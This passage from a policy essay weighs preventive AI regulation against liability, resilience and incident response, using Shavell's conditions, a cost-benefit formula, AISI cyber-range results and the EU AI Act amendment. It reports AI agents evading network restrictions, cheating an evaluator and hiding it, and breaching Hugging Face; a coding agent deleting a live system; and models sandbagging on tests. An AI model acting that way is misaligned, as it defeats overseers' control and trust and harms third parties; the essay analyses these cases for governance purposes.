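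They also want to act before harm occurs. They want early warning of whether AI can automate AI research, and they have begun giving AI agents long, open-ended research tasks. Expert reviewers have so far rejected the agents' papers. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor and his co-authors supported three preventive measures: independent audits, compulsory transparency for developers, and steps to stop AI systems from improving themselves without monitoring.

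Kapoor and Narayanan resist what they call "extraordinary" interventions. A measure is more extraordinary if it rests on anticipated harm, burdens companies instead of the people who misuse their products, or relies on emergency powers that bypass normal democratic procedures. They do not rule such measures out, but they hold that a measure needs stronger justification for each of these features it has, and also when a less restrictive alternative exists. A treaty that legislatures had properly ratified would avoid the problem of emergency powers but not the other two.

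Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that restrictions would work for long. The main techniques for building AI are well known, and they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier. To keep a dangerous capability out of circulation, governments would have to control downloadable models, then online access to capable models, and perhaps the movement of researchers. Scher and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about what enforcement would require, but they accept such measures because they consider superintelligence so dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather use those few months to prepare, and they think well-designed tests before release could help by giving defenders time.

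Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is the internet. When worms began to spread through networks and cause billions of dollars in damage, governments did not restrict access to computers. Companies improved browsers and operating systems, installed security updates faster and paid outsiders to report flaws. Researchers also built automated tools that find flaws on a scale no person can match. Attackers could download these tools too, but the tools helped defenders more because defenders had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was painful. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and earlier government action might have reduced the damage.

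For biological weapons, supporters of this approach would concentrate on the steps between reading instructions and causing an outbreak. An attacker still has to obtain genetic material, find specialised equipment and acquire practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Governments could require better screening of synthetic DNA orders, track dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to try to get around the controls. These measures would work whichever model the attacker used, including one with freely downloadable weights, which treaty inspectors could do almost nothing to control.

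A law that made DNA suppliers screen their customers would be preventive regulation, because it would apply before anyone was hurt. So Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with Scher and colleagues mainly about where to put the restriction. Huang's principle, read strictly, would seem to rule out such a law until somebody had used AI to make a pathogen.

The greatest weakness of resilience is that governments have done little to build it. It requires legislatures, agencies, companies and local services to act together, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US federal government is not known for being good at this. Restricting a few AI companies is simpler. Critical infrastructure is one of the places where defences matter most, and *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) found in December that American operators were adopting AI faster than they could protect against the risks.

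### Courts, regulators and incident response

People who oppose new restrictions on AI developers rely on three tools besides better defences. The table applies all four to the pathogen example.

| Tool | When it takes effect | What it could do in the pathogen example |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | After an injury | Make the company pay, if victims could prove its fault and it had enough money |
| Existing sector regulators | Once somebody uses AI for a purpose they supervise | Control laboratories and suppliers, but probably not the model |
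| Incident response | When something starts to go wrong | Alert health agencies, cloud providers and other developers |
| Better defences | Before and during an attack | Block orders for dangerous DNA and detect an outbreak sooner |

**Liability** lets an injured party recover money from whoever caused the injury. In a negligence case, the claimant must usually show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Courts can apply this general standard to products that no legislator foresaw.

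Copyright disputes show how widely lawsuits can be used against AI companies and how slowly they work. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) counts 142 American lawsuits over the use of copyrighted works to train AI. Butterick, a lawyer who represents plaintiffs in eight of them, brought the first after learning in 2022 that AI companies had used his works. In September 2026, the US government was still filing arguments in one case to support the view that such training is lawful. These disputes also suit the courts unusually well, because the owners of the works can be identified and the companies can afford to pay damages. If a stranger removed the safeguards from a downloaded model and used it to injure people, the victims might not find the culprit, and a court might not hold the developer responsible.

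Anyone who wants the law to address actual harm has good reason to support strong liability, because without it a company may escape both preventive regulation and regulation of actual harm. The Carolina Principles do not mention liability.

**Existing regulators** know their own sectors. A medicines agency can judge an AI system that reads scans, and an aviation authority can judge one in a cockpit. The Carolina Principles recommend relying on them because they already have expertise, enforcement powers and an understanding of the context. However, a general-purpose model may fall outside every agency's remit if a dangerous capability appears before anyone has chosen a use for the model.

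**Incident response** is what governments and companies do after prevention fails. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI companies' safety policies neglect it. Even a safeguard that works 99 times in 100 has about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of failing at least once in 100 attempts, if failures are independent.

Mengesha proposes a register of planned responses. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's servers but cannot improve itself. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would cause them to act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps, such as several companies expecting the same agency to take charge when that agency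 had no plan to do so. Companies could also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

Other fields already coordinate in similar ways. The International Health Regulations require governments to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and the IAEA has a standard scale for classifying nuclear incidents. AI incidents are harder to classify because one kind of emergency can lead to another. For example, a cyberattack could disable the safety systems of a biological laboratory. Running Mengesha's register would be a useful task for an international body and would require governments to give up little sovereignty. But as with other investments in resilience, everyone shares the benefits while a few companies and agencies bear the costs, so each has a reason to leave the work to others.

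### Harm that nobody can repair

The main objection to all these views is that some harm cannot be repaired. A court cannot compensate the dead, and no company could pay for a pandemic that killed millions. If people permanently lost control of AI, there might be no functioning court, and nobody could use the experience to write a better rule.

People who want rules to address actual harm can reply that delay also causes deaths, which are irreversible. Patients may die before AI helps to find a cure, and people may die in crashes that self-driving cars would have avoided. The Carolina Principles reflect this concern when they recommend counting the harm from delayed adoption. This is a serious objection to broad restrictions on useful products, but a weaker one to a narrow rule for the few most dangerous models, because such a rule would leave most uses of AI alone. Society can also usually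 get a delayed benefit later, though too late for those who died in the meantime, but it could not recover from extinction.

Opponents of a global authority reply that national governments can guard against disaster themselves, and that losing the race to a rival would also be hard to reverse. The second argument has some force if the winner can control the AI it builds, but the winner's nationality would matter much less if nobody can. Trump himself denies the danger, which he called a "hoax" in September.

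Supporters of resilience argue that several layers of defence can keep an accident or attack from growing into a catastrophe, while a restriction at a single point leaves society unprepared when it fails. A cheaper way to train models could defeat such a restriction. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology calls prediction a "false comfort" and recommends reacting quickly to effects that nobody can foresee, instead of trying to prevent all harm. The case for layered defences is convincing for many kinds of misuse, since an attacker who needs DNA, money or access to a power grid has to get past people who can stop him.

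The case for regulating demonstrated harm is less convincing for an AI system that could find its own way around the defences. Kapoor and Narayanan expect organisations to adopt AI slowly, which should give society time to adjust, but they acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for that adoption. Presumably, neither would an AI system acting against its developers' wishes. Mengesha, who wants much more investment in responding to failures, still concludes that prevention deserves priority where the risk is human extinction.

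## Can AI risks be identified before they cause harm?

Opponents of preventive regulation doubt that lawmakers can recognise a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. Economists were arguing about this long before frontier AI. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell compared liability with preventive regulation as ways of making companies careful. He named four conditions that determine which works better:

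- whether the company or the regulator knows more about the risk
- whether the company could pay for all the harm it might cause
- whether victims are likely to sue it
- how much each system costs to run.

### Shavell's conditions applied to frontier AI

Liability works well when a company knows more than the regulator, because the company can then choose the most effective precautions itself. Frontier AI developers do know more than regulators. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts under a United Nations mandate, pointed out in its preliminary report in July that developers largely design the safety tests for their own models. Government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share.

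However, developers do not always understand their own models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw its models' intrusion into Hugging Face mainly as a security problem. It realised later that the models had used misaligned strategies, meaning ones that conflict with what people intended, to solve hard tasks. A regulator that received reports from several companies might also notice a pattern that no single company could see. What developers know about their models compared with regulators therefore favours liability for AI, but less clearly than the same comparison would for an ordinary factory.

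**Ability to pay.** A company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of causing harm worth 1,000, and its developer is worth 100. The expected harm is 20, but the developer can expect to pay only 2, so the threat of a lawsuit reflects only a tenth of the expected harm. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) quotes the UN panel's worry about "losses too large for a single firm to cover". Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount that insurers agree to cover. This condition strongly favours regulating catastrophic risks, but not damage that a rich company could easily pay to repair.

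**Likelihood of a lawsuit.** Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police before it knew whose models were responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). OpenAI came forward five days after Hugging Face announced the attack. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists the inquiries that followed, by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. A developer would find it easier to escape attention if it stayed silent, if criminals had used a copy of its model, or if the damage took years to appear.

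Administrative cost usually favours liability over regulation, because courts spend money on a case only when somebody sues, whereas a regulator has to examine careful companies as well as careless ones. Frontier AI is a partial exception because a regulator would have to supervise only the handful of companies that train such models. But supervising each one would be expensive, and the UN panel found that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up.

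Shavell thought it is often best to combine liability with regulation, and his conditions for using each one support combining them for AI. Liability works well when the harm is limited, its cause can be identified, and the defendant can pay for it. The case for preventive rules is strongest for catastrophes, but regulators have the least experience with those, so they may not know what to require.

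### When acting early pays

A short formula shows what somebody has to believe in order to favour early measures. They pay if

*p* × *H* × (*a* − *b*) > *C*

where

- *p* is the probability that the hazard is real
- *H* is the harm it would do if nobody took any measures
- *a* is the share of that harm that early measures would avoid
- *b* is the share that measures taken after the first incident would avoid
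- *C* is the cost of the early measures, in the same units as *H*.

If *p* = 0.02, *H* = 1,000, *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.1, early measures are worth up to 0.02 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 10. If society could avoid half the harm by reacting after the first incident, *b* would be 0.5 and early measures would be worth at most 2. These values are illustrative, but they show that two people can agree on the size of a danger and still disagree about when to act.

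The value of *b* depends largely on how the harm unfolds. A late response can prevent much of the harm if criminals use AI for thousands of small frauds, because most of it is still to come when the first victim complains. It can prevent very little if the first incident is a pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI.

| Variable | People who want preventive rules | People who want to regulate demonstrated harm |
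|---|---|---|
| *p* | Too high to ignore, even if nobody can measure it | Speculative, since earlier alarms proved false |
| *H* | Could include millions of deaths or human extinction | Usually limited by other obstacles and defences |
| *a* | High, because tests and licences would stop the worst models | Low, because lawmakers who have not seen the harm will misjudge its cause |
| *b* | Near zero for harm that nobody can repair | High, because courts, companies and agencies can react |
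| *C* | Modest if the rules cover only a few developers | Large, because it includes delayed medicines and lost growth |

If lawmakers misunderstand a hazard badly enough, the rules they write early may be worse than those they would have written after seeing what went wrong. The early rules would then not be worth adopting even if they cost nothing. Opponents can make this argument without denying the danger.

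Supporters of a halt to AI development rely mainly on *H*. If *H* is a million instead of 1,000, a probability of one in 50,000 justifies the same spending as the 2 per cent in the example. This argument is a weak basis for policy when the probability is that small, because nobody can reliably distinguish one in 50,000 from one in five million. Many of the experts whom treaty supporters cite put the probability at several per cent, which would make the argument stronger.

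The formula treats *C* as a single payment, but a rule can impose costs every year, and governments find many rules hard to repeal. In the first example, a rule that costs 1 a year is worth having if it lasts less than ten years, but not if it stays in force for twenty. The formula also leaves out what lawmakers could learn by waiting, which counts against early measures. However, some early measures, such as compulsory incident reports, produce knowledge that lawmakers would not gain by waiting.

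The formula also does not specify whose harm counts. A national legislature may ignore the part of *H* that falls on foreigners, and its rules may drive a dangerous project abroad, which lowers *a*. An international body would have reason to count all the harm and could cover more of the places where developers work. It would also cost more to set up and be harder to change. The formula can therefore support international rules even where it does not support the same rules in one country.

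### What tests can reveal

Testers have to establish what a model can do before anyone can estimate *p*. In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviewed published research and presented what a broad consensus of its members accepted. The panel described the same evidence dilemma as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and explained why tests often fail to resolve it.

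Some tests have become too easy. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the best models answered 36 per cent correctly in 2023 and now answer around 95 per cent, so the test can hardly distinguish a very capable model from an even better one. A model may also have memorised the answers from its training data. The panel was more worried that models can sometimes recognise a test and mislead the people running it. Such a model could perform badly on purpose when testers check for a dangerous ability.

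The panel called the evidence dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It recommended testing models on realistic tasks instead of fixed questions, examining their internal workings, and monitoring them after release. Realistic tests are expensive, and few organisations have invested enough to build them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has built tests of whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks. It places a model in a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network, and records whether the model can take over the network without human help. The table shows the results from April to December 2026.

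| Published | Model | Simulated network | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones (small and weakly defended) | 3 of 10 |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy (stronger security) | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
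| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The April figure comes from The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, which describes a 32-step attack. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports the May results. For December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) also reports that an unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

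Zero Energy was a harder test than the earlier one, and a different kind of test. The institute had planted a way into the earlier network but, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), planted none in this one, so the models had to find weaknesses that their testers did not know about.

These results are good evidence that testers can discover a dangerous ability before it causes a disaster, but weaker evidence about how much harm to expect. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. Nobody was defending the network during the attacks, whereas a real company might have noticed the intruder and shut it out.

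The results also surprised the institute, which had expected Zero Energy to hold out "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Its earlier forecasts of cyber capability had also been too low, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. So specialists who had correctly identified the hazard still underestimated how soon models would become this capable. Such underestimates favour early action, because a government that waits until the forecast date may act after the capability has already arrived.

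### The AI agent incident of summer 2026

The intrusion into Hugging Face was a rare chance to compare warnings with events. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, introduces the panel's September brief on the intrusion. The panel used disclosures by both companies, an independent investigation by the evaluation group METR, and earlier research.

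Between May and July, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around network restrictions. They exchanged messages between runs that should have been separate, and they cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of both companies' systems. No human directed the individual steps.

Researchers had predicted this kind of failure. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio points to three conditions that researchers had long warned about: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. All three were present in the incident. But OpenAI, which knew its models better than anyone else, did not prevent the failure in its own tests. A company can evidently know that a type of accident is possible without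 knowing when it is about to have one.

The panel considered two explanations. The simpler one is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards were not keeping pace with capabilities. The more worrying one is that current training methods may give agents their own goals, leading them to deliberately break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The panel warned that stopping these agents does not show that people will be able to control more capable ones, but it did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen.

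Tucker and colleagues reject the second explanation. In their view, the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, because a system with a fixed goal, weak rules and no legitimate way to reach that goal will take a harmful shortcut. They argue that corporate liability already gives governments enough grounds to act, so governments do not need to rely on a disputed theory about catastrophe.

A government can demand secure test environments without a theory of why a model escaped, but the explanation matters for deciding whether that demand is enough. Better isolation should solve the problem if poor security was the only cause. But if training also produces agents that look for ways around restrictions, a more capable model may escape the better isolation too. One incident cannot settle which explanation is right, although repeated escapes from well-secured environments would.

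The incident also exposes a gap in some preventive proposals. According to OpenAI, the main cause was a research model that it used only internally. A regulator that examined models just before release would have acted too late to prevent the damage. The agents caused the damage during work meant partly to measure their hacking ability, so regulators who demand more tests of dangerous abilities must also control how companies run those tests.

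The outcome gives some support to opponents of early rules. Booth describes the breach as serious but its immediate consequences as limited. Investigators could study it, and companies had a chance to correct their mistakes. If most AI hazards first appear as small accidents of this kind, a late response can avoid a large share of the harm, and *b* is higher than supporters of preventive rules assume. But the first accident may not be small, and Booth adds that similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

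### Looking for warning signs after release

Some failures appear only when people use a model in their ordinary work. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that Amazon's cloud division assigned to a routine bug fix in December 2025. The agent deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. A laboratory test could easily have missed this, because the failure depended on where the agent was working and what access it had.

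Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists about whether outsiders could detect AI systems that had escaped human control. They concluded that detection is partly feasible with public information. Investigators could collect conversations in which users report deceptive behaviour, look for unexpected connections between computers, and compare what an agent tells its operators with what it does. An agent doing far more than its task requires is one useful sign.

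Public information alone would not reveal a loss of control immediately or with high confidence, because companies hold much of the best evidence. An agent that runs entirely on somebody's own computer also leaves fewer traces for outsiders to find. When Bollinger and colleagues published their methods in June, a month before OpenAI's disclosure, they had not been able to check them against a confirmed case.

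Some proposals call for an international monitoring body that is independent of AI developers. The UN panel found that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every new pattern. This finding supports creating an institution to collect and compare reports, like the proposed Global AI Observatory, but it does not by itself show that the institution should be able to stop a training run.

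### Why the probability remains unknown

Engineers in older industries can often calculate the risk of an accident they have never seen. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that broke down a reactor disaster into smaller failures, such as a broken pump or a human error. Its engineers estimated the probability of each failure and combined the estimates. Researchers are trying to do something similar for AI.

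*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports what 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance concluded at a workshop about attempts to model AI risks. They focused on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and some forms of loss of control. Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose model that people use in countless settings. An estimate based on a few scenarios leaves out the rest, so it may be only a lower bound on the total risk.

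Researchers also cannot check the results against past events, as insurers can with flood models, because the AI catastrophes they want to predict have not happened. The missing data would become available only after the harm that the calculation is meant to help prevent.

Even a perfect test of a model's abilities would not show how likely harm is. In the pathogen example, the company knows its model can guide an untrained person through dangerous work, but not how many people would try, whether they could obtain the DNA and equipment, or how quickly health officials would respond. Jackson and colleagues therefore treat a capability as a source of risk rather than the risk itself.

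The estimates also depend on how the steps of an attack are related. Suppose an attack has five steps and an AI system has a 50 per cent chance of completing each. If the chances are independent, the attack succeeds about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵). If the same skill determines success at every step, it succeeds 50 per cent of the time. Most current risk models assume independence, although Jackson and colleagues expect AI capabilities to rise and fall together. Correcting the assumption is laborious because modellers must estimate how each pair of parameters is related, and five parameters form 10 pairs while ten form 45.

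The workshop participants saw some value in comparing several imperfect models. Two models might give different estimates of the expected damage but both predict that screening DNA orders would reduce it more than another precaution. Policymakers could use that ranking immediately. To set a legal limit on risk, however, officials need cautious estimates of how bad things could get, and today's models may provide only lower bounds.

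When risk estimates are too uncertain to support a strict rule, an international certifier or treaty body would find it very hard to justify a refusal to a company or government that wanted to go ahead. But that uncertainty doesn't show that the risk is small or that no rule is necessary.

### False alarms and ordinary defences

Some AI warnings have looked excessive in hindsight. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use the model to produce deceptive text on a large scale. It released the full version nine months later, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

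In 2026, Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched a programme worth more than $100 million to secure important software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports the sceptical reply that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber tests, yet its launch led to no cyber catastrophe.

These cases are a reason to distrust confident predictions that a particular model will cause disaster, but they do not show that the precautions were pointless, because a successful precaution also leads to an uneventful outcome. To find out whether a precaution mattered, researchers would need to compare what happened with and without it. The GPT-5.5 case comes closer to this than the GPT-2 case, since OpenAI launched a comparable model for general use, but a few uneventful months cannot rule out a rare catastrophe.

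Recent evidence from the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's cyber defence agency, is more useful to opponents of new restrictions. According to its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published in November 2026, good security practice would prevent nearly all the AI-assisted attacks the agency had seen. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, and the agency had seen a marked rise in them since September.

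This is good evidence for the resilience approach. An organisation that installs updates promptly and controls access to its systems does not need to know which model an attacker is using. The finding also suggests that *b* is fairly high for ordinary cyberattacks, because defenders can still correct their weaknesses after the first attacks.

However, the NCSC was describing attacks that had already happened, often with cheap open models or illegally resold access. A week later, AISI published its results for the two strongest OpenAI models, which had broken into a better-protected network. The NCSC's response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, warned that frontier AI had changed the risk calculation for every organisation. Good practice may still be enough against models this capable, but the November finding cannot show that it will be.

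Many organisations also fail to follow good practice. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, blamed the danger on weaknesses that people had "tolerated for far too long". Martin adds that in June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyberattack and defence within months. In early November, experts had still not seen a rise in exploitation to match the number of weaknesses software makers were discovering. Three weeks later the NCSC reported the increase in attacks. The June warning was therefore broadly right, although for several months a sceptic could reasonably have called it a false alarm.

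### Triggers as a compromise

People who disagree about *p* today may still agree on which result would change their minds. A trigger makes that agreement a rule under which companies have only light duties until the chosen result or event occurs.

Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability from evidence, shows why both sides might accept this. Suppose both put the probability of a hazard at 2 per cent and its harm at 1,000, and that a proposed restriction costs 5 and would avoid 60 per cent of the harm. A supporter of preventive rules thinks a late response would avoid 10 per cent. The restriction would then avoid 10 more in expected harm than waiting would, which exceeds its cost, so the supporter wants it now. An opponent thinks a late response would avoid 50 per cent. The difference is then only 2, which is less than the cost, so the opponent would rather wait.

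Suppose a test gives a positive result for 80 per cent of real hazards and 10 per cent of harmless models. A positive result raises the probability of a real hazard to about 14 per cent. The restriction is then worth 14 to the opponent, who should accept it. A negative result lowers the probability to about 0.5 per cent, which makes the restriction worth only 2.3 to the supporter, who should agree to do without it. Both can act on the test result even though they still disagree about late responses.

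The agreement depends on the quality of the test, as the table shows. Each restriction still costs 5.

| Real hazards detected | False alarms | Value to the opponent after a positive result | Value to the supporter after a negative result | Do both follow the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 14.0 | 2.3 | Yes |
| 30% | 10% | 5.8 | 7.8 | No, the supporter wants the restriction anyway |
| 80% | 50% | 3.2 | 4.0 | No, the opponent still refuses it |

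A model that recognises tests and hides its abilities would lower the detection rate, as in the second row, and give supporters good reason to reject a negative result. Tests that often mistake harmless skill for danger would raise the false alarm rate and give opponents reason to reject a positive result. A trigger needs tests that are reliable in both respects, and the UN panel's findings suggest that hidden abilities are now the harder problem.

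Lawmakers would also have to define the trigger precisely. Several AI companies have already promised measures such as pausing deployment or tightening security if a model reaches a specified capability. Jackson and colleagues point out that many of these thresholds are too vague to enforce consistently because they use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon. A better definition would state who takes the test, what help they receive, and how much better they must do with the model than without it.

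A trigger must come early enough for the stronger measure to work. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run. A rule that took effect when a model succeeded half the time would have given no warning, because no tested model had a success rate between those two. The same rule applied to The Last Ones, the easier network, would have taken effect in May, about seven months earlier. Regulators could therefore use a series of increasingly difficult tests and attach a stronger duty to each. The drawback is that some restrictions would begin before a model was dangerous.

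Finally, someone other than the developer has to be able to run the test, including on models the company uses only internally. If no outsider has the right to test internal models, a company could delay a trigger by not looking for the dangerous ability. An international body could ask institutes in several countries to repeat the test, which would reduce the chance that one government overlooked a bad result to protect its own industry.

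Opponents might accept a trigger based on a real incident more readily than one based on a laboratory result. For example, a second case of AI agents breaking into another company's systems could trigger compulsory inspections of test environments. This kind of trigger avoids the problem of hidden abilities, but it requires compulsory reporting and is useless against a hazard whose first incident is a catastrophe.

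### Findings that would change each side's view

Supporters of preventive rules would have reason to worry less if researchers could show that models were not hiding abilities from them, and independent tests then found no dangerous abilities. They should also worry less if attackers gained wide access to models as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra and well-run organisations still kept the attackers out. Further accidents that began small and that people contained before anyone was seriously hurt would raise reasonable estimates of *b*.

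Opponents would have reason to reconsider if AI-assisted attackers regularly defeated organisations that followed the NCSC's advice. A controlled experiment could also provide strong evidence without hurting anyone. Researchers could give untrained volunteers a harmless laboratory task that requires the same skills as making a pathogen, and compare those who had a frontier model with those who had only the internet. A large difference would remove much of the doubt about whether a model could help an attacker, though it would not show how many people would attempt an attack.

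Some people would keep their positions whichever of these results occurred. Those who accept only an actual injury as evidence would reject the volunteer experiment whatever it found. A good result also could not much reassure people who believe that a superintelligence could hide its abilities from every test and that its first serious failure would be fatal.

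## Can law keep pace with AI and still bind?

Even with a well-chosen trigger, lawmakers have to write the stronger rule and revise it when AI develops in a way they did not expect. Many supporters of a preventive institution doubt that national or European law can do this. They call such law rigid, which can mean three things:

- **Slow to make:** years pass between the first draft and the first binding duty.
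- **Hard to amend:** lawmakers can correct the text only by repeating most of the procedure that produced it.
- **Too specific:** the text names particular products, uses or numbers, so a new case falls outside it.

A law may have one of these faults without the others. Tax codes are very specific, but parliaments amend them every year. Many constitutions are hard to amend, but their wording is general enough to cover new cases.

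### The EU AI Act and its first amendment

The European Union's AI Act was slow to make. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, the Parliament and the Council agreed on its content in December 2023, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, 39 months after the proposal. Its duties began in stages. The first bans applied from February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models from August 2025, while most of the remaining duties were due to follow in August 2026.

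ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, about halfway through this process. The original proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers added them before the final vote. If they had moved faster, they might have passed a law that had no specific rules for the most important AI products of the following year.

Most of the Act is preventive. The European Commission's *AI Act* describes four levels of risk. The Act bans some practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. It classes other uses as high-risk, such as sorting job applications or scoring exams. Providers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, document how the systems work, allow for human oversight and show that the systems meet the requirements before selling them. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce risks to society as a whole, protect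 the models from theft and report serious incidents.

The Act also lets the Commission change some details by delegated act, without new legislation. The Commission can change the compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations and add high-risk uses within the areas the Act already lists. Such a change takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, which either can extend by another three. The Commission cannot ban a new practice by delegated act, because only the legislature can change the Act's essential elements. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

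Lawmakers used the full procedure for the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the first substantive amendment of the AI Act. The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025 and the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The process took about eight months, roughly a fifth as long as the original Act took.

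The high-risk duties would have begun six days later. The amendment moved them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The European Union explained in the preamble that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise companies. The law had set companies a deadline without ensuring that the standards would be ready.

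The Commission had proposed a more flexible start for the duties, a set time after the Commission confirmed that the standards and guidance were available, with a final date in case they never were. The Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates, which make it easier for companies to plan. But if the standards are late again, only another law can move the deadline.

The amendment also banned "nudification" apps, which make realistic intimate images of people without their consent, and AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect in December 2026. It was a reaction to harm, since the preamble cites the "deployment and widespread use" of such systems after lawmakers adopted the Act. But it will also prevent harm from now on, because it covers apps that have not yet hurt anyone.

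Its wording is also less specific than the word "nudification" suggests. The ban covers systems built to make such images, and any other system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces them if its provider has not taken reasonable and adequate precautions. Under the preamble, adequacy depends partly on the state of the art, so providers will have to do more as better safeguards appear.

| Event | What it shows |
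|---|---|
| The Act took 39 months from proposal to force | Rigidity |
| Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations | Adaptation |
| The Commission can change the compute threshold by delegated act | Adaptation |
| Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties | Rigidity, because only a new law could move a date that had become impractical, and adaptation, because that law arrived in time |
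| Lawmakers banned nudification apps | Reaction to harm |

Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that, with the amendment, "Brussels only bought (itself) more time". The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) presents the amendment as a way to help companies while keeping the law's main provisions. Both descriptions fit the postponement, which changed when the duties begin but left most of their content unchanged.

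The amendment is weak evidence that the EU can tighten its rules quickly. Its most urgent part gave companies relief they wanted, and few politicians would defend nudification apps. A strict new rule for frontier models would meet far more resistance. However, the amendment did not postpone the existing duties for general-purpose models, which matter most for the risks a preventive institution would address.

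### Three American states with one template

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law for frontier AI developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that all three laws share a core template. Their main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, and earn over $500 million a year.

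| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Safety framework | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Publish and follow |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
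| Maximum penalty for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

A safety framework is a document in which the developer explains how it will identify and reduce catastrophic risks. Each state leaves most of the content to the company and requires the company to follow what it wrote. This keeps the law from being too specific, since a developer can add a new hazard to its framework without waiting for the legislature. But a company can also comply by writing a weak framework and following it.

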